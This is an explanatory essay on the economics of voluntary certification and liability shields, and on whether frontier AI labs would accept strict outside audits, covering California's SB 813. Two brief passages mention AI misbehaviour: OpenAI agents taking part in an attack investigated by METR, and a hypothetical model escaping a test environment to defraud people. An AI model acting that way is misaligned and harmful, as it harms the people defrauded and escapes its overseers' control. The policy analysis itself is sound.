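# Why Firms Voluntarily Seek Strict Outside Certification, and Whether AI Labs Would

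## What voluntary certification is and what makes it strict

Certification is a written finding by an outside body, the certifier, that a firm, product or process meets a stated standard. It is voluntary when no law requires the firm to obtain it. Factories get certified for their quality controls, farms for their growing methods, and software companies for their protection of customer data. Sellers of AI products have begun to obtain certificates, and the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier AI developers, or AI labs) are discussing outside checks for themselves.

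Strict certification can be expensive and intrusive for a firm, and the firm may fail. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even a light outside audit of a frontier AI developer might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and last from several weeks to a few months, while the deepest kind could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. The firm also has to show outsiders things it normally hides, such as internal risk assessments, incident reports and perhaps the model's inner workings. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that re-running a company's safety tests takes a lot of time and computing power and may expose trade secrets. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official international vocabulary of the field, notes that an assessment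 can end by demonstrating that the requirements are not fulfilled.

Yet some firms ask for outside certification. In September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht (2026) summarises in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Later that month the White House released an accord under which large AI companies are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with examinations of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and has an interest in tighter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. It is harder to explain why a firm would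 volunteer for strict certification than why it would volunteer at all.

### Standards, audits, certificates and approvals

A standard is a document that sets out rules or characteristics for common and repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates two kinds of standard with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material, while a design standard requires copper of a given thickness and diameter.

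In an audit, an auditor gathers and weighs evidence about whether a firm or product meets such requirements. Certification is the decision and formal statement that may follow. A manufacturer that vouches for its own goods is making what the trade calls a supplier's declaration. A customer may also inspect a supplier for its own purposes. A statement counts as certification only if it comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user.

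In accreditation, a higher body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies themselves face weaker checks than one might expect. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies attest to their own compliance with the relevant standard, though in some systems their peers also examine them.

Government clearance and approval differ from voluntary certification because a firm may not lawfully sell the product without them. In American medical device regulation, clearance generally means that the regulator finds a new product substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and approval means that the maker has shown the product itself to be safe and effective. A certificate from a private body can also be legally required. Makers of radio transmitters in the United States, for instance, must get one from a private organisation that the Federal Communications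 Commission has approved.

ISO/IEC notes that the assurance a certificate conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees," so a certificate helps a firm in court only when a statute, a contract or a judge gives it weight. Most outside testing of frontier AI models is not certification. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors who confirm a developer's results, try other methods, or lend expertise that the developer lacks, and none of this has to end in a pass or a fail. In August 2025 the Forum reported that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities did not yet exist, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still found no generally accepted audit criteria that were sufficiently detailed.

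### Why buyers need someone else's word

Certificates have value because buyers cannot check everything themselves, and how much help they need depends on the good. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the usual examples. Clothes are a search good, which shoppers can judge before paying. Wine is an experience good, which buyers can judge only when they drink it after purchase. Organic food is a credence good, which buyers may never be able to judge, since a carrot from a sprayed field can look and taste like any other. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good".

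The label covers two different problems. A car owner can tell after a repair whether the car runs, but not whether it needed all the new parts on the bill. A buyer of organic food knows what to ask for but cannot tell whether the farmer supplied it. Certification mostly addresses the second problem.

An AI model is partly an experience good. A company that pays for one learns within weeks whether it writes usable code, but will not learn whether a thief could copy the model from the developer's servers, or whether the developer competently tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. Those are credence qualities, and they pose a further problem because the people harmed by a failure may never have been customers.

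Better information alone may not make sellers supply the quality buyers need. Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers in a market where only the seller knew which quality the buyer needed. In theory, such a market works well if either sellers must supply sufficient quality (liability) or buyers can verify which quality they received (verifiability). In the experiment, liability made a large difference and verifiability made little or none. The set-up resembles car repair more than organic food, so the result doesn't settle whether certificates work.

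### How voluntary is voluntary?

"Voluntary" covers a wide range of situations, which differ in what a firm loses when it declines.

| Degree of choice | What the firm loses by declining | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Only the certificate | A factory that wants an outside check on its own quality controls |
| Condition for a protected word or mark | The right to use it | "Organic" on food; the Energy Star label on appliances |
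| A customer's condition | The sale | A software supplier whose corporate customers insist on a security report |
| Choice between legal routes | Whatever the harder route offers | A medical device maker that could take a lighter or a heavier review |
| Choice under threat of law | A chance to forestall or shape a mandate | An AI developer that backs an industry testing body while lawmakers draft bills |

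Plain mandates, such as the independent safety testing that American law requires for children's products, would come after the last row. A firm can avoid them only by not making the product.

Few real cases belong purely in the top row. A factory with a spotless quality system often has a large customer who asked about it. AI proposals openly mix the rows. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for the idea, describes a market of licensed private verifiers to which AI companies would "opt in" for a trusted signal and for legal clarity. The companies would be free to choose, but there would be a legal reward for joining. Such a verifier is usually called an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government approves to assess AI developers or their models. California's legislature passed a bill on IVOs, SB 813, in August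 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill requires a state agency to approve such organisations by January 2028. A developer that invites outside examiners while bills like this are moving is still making a choice, but one prompted in part by the prospect of legislation.

If every large customer in another industry insists on a certificate, we can learn little from the number of firms that hold it about whether firms would seek it without that pressure.

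### Five parts of strictness

Strict certification is the kind that a significant share of applicants would fail unless they made costly changes, and it relies on deep access and repeated checks. Whether a certificate is strict depends on five things: the level of the standard, the certifier's access, the certifier's independence, the chance of failing, and the checks after the award. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, so a demanding standard is worth little if the certifier only reads what the firm sends.

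How demanding a standard is depends partly on its scope. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot establish that the pot is safe. Narrowing the scope is probably the easiest way to make a certificate undemanding, since every word on it can still be true. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that mandated audits of AI hiring tools and seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A demanding standard also needs reliable tests. For frontier AI, according to the same group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), even specialists struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure.

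Assessors' access ranges from very little to nearly everything. With the least access, an assessor sends questions to a model from outside and accepts the company's documents without checking them. The assessor can then find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not a gap between written policy and daily practice, or a system that nobody mentioned. Brundage and colleagues, who sort audits into four levels of assurance, want serious audits to include training logs, records of release decisions, staff interviews and versions of the model without its safeguards. Today developers and assessors mostly settle access in private contracts. A New York State bill would have a state office set the level of access that large developers must give.

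It is hard to pay for outside assessment of AI labs without making the assessor depend on the lab. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an attack in which OpenAI's agents had taken part, it used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which Stan reports OpenAI supplied free of charge. An investigation on this scale therefore relied on the goodwill of the company under investigation, though that need not have biased the findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further and describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. That is broadly fair, although British and American government institutes have also tested models before release. The usual remedies from accounting can't simply be applied to AI. Financial auditors commonly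 treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their fees, and a specialist AI auditor would have trouble staying below that line because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

The chance of failing is the hardest part of strictness for outsiders to judge. A scheme that nobody fails may be a rubber stamp, but it may also be one that weak firms avoid, or one that lets firms fix what the examiner finds before a result is published. Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to allow such fixes. A published pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how strict a scheme is. Better evidence would be how many applicants withdrew, what the successful ones had to change, and what those changes cost.

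After awarding a certificate, certifiers carry out repeated checks, called surveillance, to keep it valid, and they can suspend or withdraw it. In the American scheme for radio transmitters, certifiers must test samples of products they have already passed, taken from the supplier or the open market, and report to the regulator each year. These checks are unusually important for AI because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or access to tools in an afternoon, and an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that certificates lapse or drop in level automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

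### What an AI certificate could cover

A certificate for a frontier AI developer could cover the company's practices, a model, or a product that someone builds on a model.

A certificate for company practices would resemble those that many firms hold for quality or information security. The certifier would look at who decides on a release, how the company protects its models from theft and what happens after an incident. Brundage and colleagues favour this wide view because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company. A company whose public model behaves well may also have a riskier one that only staff use. Safeguards on the public version also don't help if someone steals the underlying model and runs it without them.

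A certificate for a single model would be narrower and easier to test. Fathom wants verifiers to examine models with their own tools, and calls this "an independent crash-test of the product" rather than an audit of paperwork. The worry about paperwork is reasonable because a firm can write excellent procedures and ignore them. But a crash test result applies to only one design of car, and AI developers revise models far more often than carmakers revise cars.

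Certificates for products already exist. Desai describes AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that includes technical tests every quarter. Business customers can use such a certificate directly because it covers the product they are buying. It is also the least informative of the three about whether the lab itself is safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that a certificate for a downstream product can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

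### Four explanations

There are four main accounts of why firms would or would not seek strict certification. On the signalling account, good firms seek it because worse firms would find it too difficult or expensive to obtain, so buyers can use the certificate to judge quality they cannot see. On the liability account, firms accept strict scrutiny in exchange for protection from lawsuits, which can range from a favourable presumption in court to full immunity. On the outside-pressure account, buyers, insurers and lawmakers with a bill ready make refusal worse for the firm than the examination. On the sceptical account, firms with a free choice mostly pick lenient certifiers, and strict certification spreads only where somebody imposes it.

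## The view that good firms certify to stand out

The case for signalling starts from the problem that good firms lose out when buyers can't recognise them. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as its example. An owner learns over time whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell for the same price. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average car on sale gets worse, so buyers lower their offers and more owners withdraw.

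In Akerlof's example, this stops trade entirely. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so both sides could gain from trading. But at a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody will pay 1 for it. A lower price doesn't help, because more owners of better cars drop out and the average car on offer is still worth only three quarters of its price to a buyer.

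Owners of good cars would therefore pay for a way to prove that their cars are good. Akerlof mentions several existing methods, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and the licensing of doctors, and counts diplomas as a form of certification. He also observes that in such markets the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, because buyers judge each seller by the group's average. A certificate can redirect the reward to the firm that earned it, but only if buyers have a reason to believe the certificate.

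### When a certificate separates good firms from bad

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out what makes a signal believable. The model has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make either more productive, but each unit costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would bear a cost of 1.5 to earn 1 more, so doesn't get the education. The more productive worker does, because the same raise costs only 0.75. The employer finds that the educated recruits are the more productive ones and keeps the rule.

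This works only because education is harder for the worse worker. If it were equally hard for both, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

The same reasoning applies to certificates. In the invented figures below, the cost covers the certifier's fee, staff time and any changes the firm must make to pass.

| Case | What the certificate earns | Cost to a safe firm | Cost to an unsafe firm | Who certifies |
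|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 50 | 20 | 70 | Only the safe firm |
| Laxer test | 50 | 20 | 40 | Both firms |
| Strict test, small reward | 15 | 20 | 70 | Neither firm |

With the strict test, the safe firm gains 30 by applying and the unsafe firm would lose 20, so only the safe firm applies and buyers can trust the certificate. With the laxer test, the unsafe firm gains 10, so it also applies. Buyers can then no longer use the certificate to tell the firms apart, and once they notice this they will stop paying 50 for it. In the last case, a certificate would still be informative, but neither firm would apply because even the safe one would lose 5.

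Making a test harder can stop it from working as a signal. If a harder test cost the safe firm 60 and the unsafe firm 110, neither would apply for a reward of 50. For only the safe firm to apply, the reward has to lie between the two firms' costs. The gap between those costs can come from repairs that only the unsafe firm needs, or from the risk of failing. If the examination costs every firm 20 but an unsafe firm passes only one time in five, the unsafe firm would pay 20 for an expected reward of 10.

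Unlike education in Spence's model, the effort to get certified may do some good. If the reward for passing the strict test rose to 80, the unsafe firm would find it worthwhile to spend 70 on real repairs and certify too. Both firms would then hold the certificate, as they do under the laxer test, but both would be safe. High uptake can therefore result from either a lax test or real repairs, and an observer has to know what firms changed in order to pass.

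Spence is less optimistic about signalling than some people who cite the model. If half of the workers are of each kind and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the education rule, the better worker ends up with 1.25 after costs and the worse one with 1, so both are worse off. Raising the required level further wastes more effort without sorting workers any better. Spence also describes a stable situation in which everyone gets the diploma because employers think badly of anyone without it, so the diploma conveys no information. An industry in which every firm pays for the same undemanding certificate may be in the same situation, even though each firm is acting sensibly.

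### When buyers treat silence as bad news

A more optimistic argument is that firms reveal their quality without a mandate because silence looks bad. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) trace its name, "unravelling", to a 1978 paper by Viscusi on labour markets, and its best-known versions to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981.

A simple example has five firms whose safety is worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to buyers. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If all five keep quiet, buyers pay each of them the average, 30, so the firm worth 50 proves its figure. The average of the silent firms then drops to 25, so the firm worth 40 does the same. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, and buyers can infer that its safety is worth 10.

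A modest cost is enough to stop this. If proof costs 12, the best two firms still provide it, but the firm worth 30 would be left with 18. It does better by staying silent with the two worst firms, because buyers then value each of the three at their average of 20. The silent firms therefore include a mediocre one as well as bad ones. Dranove and Jin say theory predicts that whenever disclosure is costly, only firms above some threshold disclose.

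The argument also requires that buyers notice when a firm discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion, and that firms know their own quality. If some firms have never tested themselves, a firm with bad results can pass for one with no results. Firms can also share an interest in staying silent. Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because the information would have put people off smoking altogether.

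Salad dressing is a good test of this view because makers could print the fat content on a label cheaply and credibly. According to Dranove and Jin, a study by Mathios found that many makers of higher-fat dressings left it off until American law required it. The dressings with the most fat then lost a significant share of their sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, the new labels should not have hurt those sales.

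Health insurers were harder for buyers to judge. Jin found that only about half of American health maintenance organisations, which combine insurance with a network of doctors, voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national review body. Cost was not the main obstacle, because some went through the assessment and then told the body not to publish their individual results. Those that allowed publication were better on average, but the two groups overlapped, so a buyer who assumed that every insurer that did not disclose was bad would often have been wrong.

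### How much a monopoly certifier reveals

The certifier is usually a business with its own reasons to reveal more or less information, though I have treated it as neutral so far.

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

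Suppose, for example, that firms' quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers expect every firm to hold the certificate, so they treat a firm without one as worth 0. If almost any firm can pass, buyers value a certified firm at the average, 50, and the certifier can charge every firm nearly that much. Suppose instead that the certifier publishes exact scores. Weak firms then have no reason to pay for a low score, and buyers value uncertified firms at the average quality of that group, which is above 0. The most profitable fee is now 25. Only the better half of firms will pay it, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per firm in the market, about a quarter of what it earned when almost any firm could pass.

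Changing the assumptions behind this result can reverse it. Dranove and Jin report that a monopoly certifier may reveal more if it commits to its criteria before firms decide how much to invest in quality, or if buyers already have some information. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, although it may instead let firms shop for a lenient certifier. Using a different model, *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard and tests fewer sellers. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a single certifier for AI labs would be lax.

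Pass/fail certificates are common. According to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers withhold detail, product testers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. A pass/fail certificate limits how far an excellent firm can stand out, because a firm that barely passed gets the same certificate.

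### Evidence from factories and online sellers

The best-known tests of signalling are studies of factories. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a factory to set objectives, train staff, assign responsibilities and audit itself, but it doesn't limit how much the factory pollutes. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, studied which of 7,899 American factories obtained the certificate, using data from 1995 to 2001. They reasoned that if certification gives buyers information they lack, factories should seek it most when buyers know least or have most reason to worry.

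To test this, they measured how far each factory was from the nearest plant in the industry that bought most of the type of goods it made, how much of that type of goods was exported, and whether the factory shared an owner with a potential buyer. They estimated each factory's chance of certifying in the following year, controlling for factors such as size, regulation and experience with similar standards. They also controlled for whether a factory supplied carmakers, since Ford, GM and Toyota had announced a preference for certified suppliers. A separate analysis of 3,300 factories distinguished the decision to adopt an environmental management system from the decision to have it certified.

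Factories farther from likely buyers were more likely to certify in every version of the analysis. Factories in exporting industries were too, though this result was weaker in the full data. Certification was also more common among factories that shared an owner with a potential buyer, which doesn't fit the view that good firms certify to stand out to strangers. King and colleagues explain this as monitoring, because a buyer tied to one supplier can't easily leave if standards slip and so wants evidence that the supplier is maintaining them.

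Certified factories were more likely to have a working environmental management system, but certification added little to environmental performance beyond what an uncertified system achieved. A distant buyer could reasonably take the certificate as evidence that a factory had procedures in place, which is weaker than evidence that it polluted little.

If signalling works, certified factories should also win more business, especially where buyers struggle to learn about suppliers. But factories would also grow faster after certification if large customers refused to buy from uncertified suppliers, so growth alone could not rule out outside pressure.

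In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus studied the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site, using changes in sellers' status that came close to a natural experiment. The badge raised demand most in categories where few other sellers had one. It also helped sellers with short records more than those with long ones, so a good reputation seems to partly substitute for certification.

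That can cause trouble when the test is weak. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Edelman of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy. Sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, which Edelman attributes to the lack of substantial checks. This is worse than the laxer test in the table, which only made the certificate uninformative. Well-known honest sites may have had little need of a seal, while dubious ones had a lot to gain from it. Spence's condition concerns costs, but a certificate can also mislead if bad firms gain more from it than good ones do.

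### Would certification cost a careless AI lab more?

Brundage and colleagues make this case for frontier AI. They argue that broad and lasting adoption of AI requires credible scrutiny by independent experts, which would allow more confident investment and use, especially in high-stakes sectors. They say publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Confidentiality is also a reason to doubt that unravelling would work here. A lab can't prove that its security is good by posting the details online, because thieves could read them too, but an auditor could inspect them in private and publish a conclusion.

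The trust argument is a better reason for the industry to want audits than for any one lab to pay for one. If audits made hospitals more willing to use AI in general, a lab that refused an audit would gain customers too. This is the problem Akerlof described, in which the rewards go to the group. A lab would seek an audit to stand out only if it expected customers to prefer it to unaudited rivals. Besides making the trust argument, Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI.

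Spence's condition then requires that passing be more burdensome for a careless lab than for a careful one. The auditor's fee would do little to separate them, since both would pay about the same and even several million dollars a year is small for a company that trains frontier models. The risk to trade secrets doesn't separate them either, because it is greatest for the lab with the most valuable secrets, which could be careful or careless.

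The repairs a lab would need to make, however, depend on how careful it already is. A lab that already guards its models against theft, records its release decisions and investigates incidents can show an auditor the evidence. A careless lab would have to start doing all of this, perhaps while holding back a product, or accept a bad report. The difference could be large, but only if the auditor looks deeply enough to notice what is missing.

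Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. A careless lab could prepare that system well without fixing its other weaknesses, so the audit would resemble the laxer test in the table. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. A careless lab would probably find this audit much harder to pass. But auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

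An audit could even penalise the careful lab. A lab that searches hard for dangerous behaviour in its models will probably find more of it than a lab that barely looks, so an auditor who relied on each company's own list of problems would rate the careful lab as less safe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of checking those the company picked, which would reduce this problem.

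It is harder to defend the assumption that certification would be rewarded than the assumption that its cost would differ between labs. Frontier developers are few and already famous, and the eBay results suggest that a certificate would do more for a newcomer. But these developers are known mostly for what their models can do, so an audit could still give customers new information about whether someone could steal those models. Customers might not pay for that information, though. A company choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for protection against a biological attack that would mostly harm other people, so a certificate that only careful labs could obtain might still earn them less than it cost.

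## The view that firms certify for protection from lawsuits

A certificate may pay for itself by lowering what a developer expects to lose in court, even if customers don't value it or know about it. A liability shield is any legal rule that lowers a certified firm's exposure to lawsuits. These lawsuits are mostly tort claims, in which someone who has been injured or lost property seeks compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the harm.

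### What a shield is worth

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of having to pay a $2 billion award. Its expected cost is $40 million a year, so a shield that removes 75% of that cost is worth $30 million. If certification costs $10 million in fees and $25 million in delayed release, the developer would lose $5 million by certifying and should decline. If the delay costs only $10 million, the developer comes out $10 million ahead. In this example, a faster certifier does more to attract the developer than a cheaper one, because the shorter delay saves $15 million and even free certification would save only $10 million.

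The table varies these invented figures, which are in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | Expected cost of lawsuits | Value of the shield | Cost of certifying | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay | 40 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Short delay | 40 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Short delay, but only a 0.2% chance of the award | 4 | 3 | 20 | −17 |
| Short delay, but the shield removes only 10% of the cost | 40 | 4 | 20 | −16 |
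| Short delay, but the shield covers only a fifth of the lawsuits | 40 | 6 | 20 | −14 |

Protection from lawsuits is worth little where liability is weak, as in the third case. Someone harmed by a stranger who misused an AI model may struggle to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, or that its carelessness caused the harm. If such claims nearly always fail, a certificate adds little protection.

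Uncertain liability is harder to price. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks that tort law almost certainly already covers some harms from frontier AI, but that courts or legislatures have yet to work out which. A developer that sees an even chance of courts rejecting these claims altogether would halve its estimate of the shield's value, from $30 million to $15 million. But companies may pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of a ruinous one, as people do when they insure a house. They would also have to allow for the chance that courts interpret an untested shield narrowly.

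The last row matters because American tort law is mostly state law. A California shield might not protect a developer sued in Texas, which is one reason Ball would prefer Congress to create the shield.

There is some historical support for the idea that firms value such protection. Ball describes how, by the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment were struggling to afford liability insurance or to get it at all. Congress set up a separate compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, which Ball calls a workaround to keep vaccines viable to manufacture. This is good evidence that firms facing heavy liability want protection from it, but the vaccine scheme doesn't show whether they would submit to strict voluntary certification to get it.

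### From evidence to immunity

Legislators can give a certificate several kinds of legal effect. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Form | What it does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The court may consider the certificate and decides how much weight it deserves |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court concludes that the firm took reasonable care unless the other side disproves it |
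| Affirmative defence | The firm defeats the claim if it proves that it held the certificate and met any other conditions |
| Cap on damages | The firm can still lose, but pays no more than a set amount |
| Preemption or immunity | The claim fails at the outset, either because federal law displaces the state law behind it (preemption) or because the firm is exempt from such suits (immunity) |

Details such as the size of a cap can change this order. A $500 million cap would remove 75% of the $2 billion award in the example, but a $1.9 billion cap would remove only 5% and be worth less than a good affirmative defence. Some of these protections already exist outside AI. Several states give companies with recognised cybersecurity programmes an affirmative defence, and federal law preempts many injury claims over certain medical devices.

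A rebuttable presumption that a firm took reasonable care can give it little protection against a negligence claim. The injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so if ordinary evidence of it is enough to overturn the presumption, their task has hardly changed. The presumption helps the firm more if the law requires unusually strong evidence to overturn it, or lets a judge dismiss weak cases early. It doesn't help under strict liability, where a firm has to pay however careful it was.

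### The case that Ball and Fathom make

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, proposes exempting certified AI developers from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards and certify the developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would undergo an annual audit. A developer would lose the exemption if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the certifier could withdraw it if the developer broke the standard. The commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

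The exemption would not cover the developer's own accidents. For example, if a model escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people online, Ball thinks the developer could and probably should be liable.

Ball objects to misuse claims because much other activity is coming to depend on AI, as it does on electricity or the telephone. A victim of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company. Courts often ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball argues that almost any harm is foreseeable to a company that sells intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which someone owns a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the owner were liable for everything the drinkers later did, nobody could afford to sell the water.

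He also has practical objections. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money, so if a small company builds a careless product on a large developer's model, the large developer is the more likely target. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety rules, in whatever order the cases arrived, and one bad ruling could set back American developers in their competition with China. The system is also expensive. By the estimates Ball cites, victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85% under the vaccine scheme.

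The telephone comparison supports Ball less than it seems to. Many of the industries with this protection are, as he acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas an AI developer could refuse certification and remain under today's law. Developers can also do more about misuse than the owner of the spring, who never sees the buyer again after selling the water. Ball's own list of safeguards for frontier developers includes monitoring use for illicit requests, which could let a developer spot and block a fraudster.

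His argument also creates a difficulty for his proposal. If it convinced legislators that developers should not be liable for misuse, they could exempt all developers by law, and none would need a certificate for protection. Offering protection in return for certification works only if uncertified firms still face a serious threat of lawsuits.

Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation and puts more weight on certainty. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists "legal certainty and tort protection" among the possible rewards for developers, along with a competitive advantage and insurance cover. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a summary of an event, reports that a Fathom speaker described weaker protection than Ball's, a rebuttable presumption that the developer had met a heightened standard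 of care. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear what developers are liable for. If so, a recognised certificate could help a developer buy insurance as well as win cases, which would make even limited protection worth more than the damages the developer expects to avoid.

### How California's shield shrank

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would have given developers substantial protection from lawsuits. The state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, known at the time as multistakeholder regulatory organizations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer of a certified system would have had an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. Ball's plan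 is less generous in one respect, because it would also withhold protection for recklessness and gross negligence.

By 1 May 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, had replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the certificate had to be in force at the time of the injury, and that admissible evidence could overcome the presumption if the court found that the evidence contradicted it. This is close to the weak presumption described above. The presumption would also have required a developer to keep renewing its certificate as it updated its models.

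The January 2026 version of the bill proposed a state commission to designate the certifiers, now called IVOs. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions, though an older cost estimate in the same document still mentions the presumption. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". It had other reasons to oppose the bill, but this complaint was correct, because a developer would have taken on the burden of certification and received no stated legal benefit. The Consumer Attorneys of California were still listed as opponents even after the protection was dropped.

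That summer, an amendment restored a small benefit by making an audit under either of the bill's two proposed kinds of state standard relevant evidence in a lawsuit (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). One kind covered minimum compliance with the law, and the other, more demanding kind covered advanced safety. Further amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the instruction to develop the two standards but kept the evidence clause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

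The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no presumption, defence, cap or immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it makes the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." This is the weakest protection in the table, and it may add almost nothing, because a developer accused of negligence could probably have offered a good audit as evidence without the statute. The clause also refers to the fact of an audit and not to its result, so a plaintiff could presumably use a damning audit just as a developer could use a favourable one.

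The law tells a state agency to develop criteria for recognising expert auditors as IVOs, but it does not require developers to hire one or set up a certificate that amounts to a formal pass. Failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability. On the figures used earlier, a developer with nothing else to gain would not spend $20 million for what the law offers.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, nevertheless feared that the clause would push companies into getting audits defensively. It asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit could not be used to establish fault, but the final text doesn't say this. A plaintiff might therefore tell a jury that the developer had turned down an audit that its rivals accepted. Jurors could take that refusal as a bad sign, much as buyers are supposed to take a seller's silence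 about quality. This fear might lead more firms to seek audits, but a firm that only wants to be able to tell a jury it was audited has no reason to choose the most demanding audit.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a client while auditing it, or take on a client if a financial or business tie is likely to compromise their judgement. These rules could make an audit more persuasive in court, but they don't give the audited developer any further protection.

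### Connecticut's pilot

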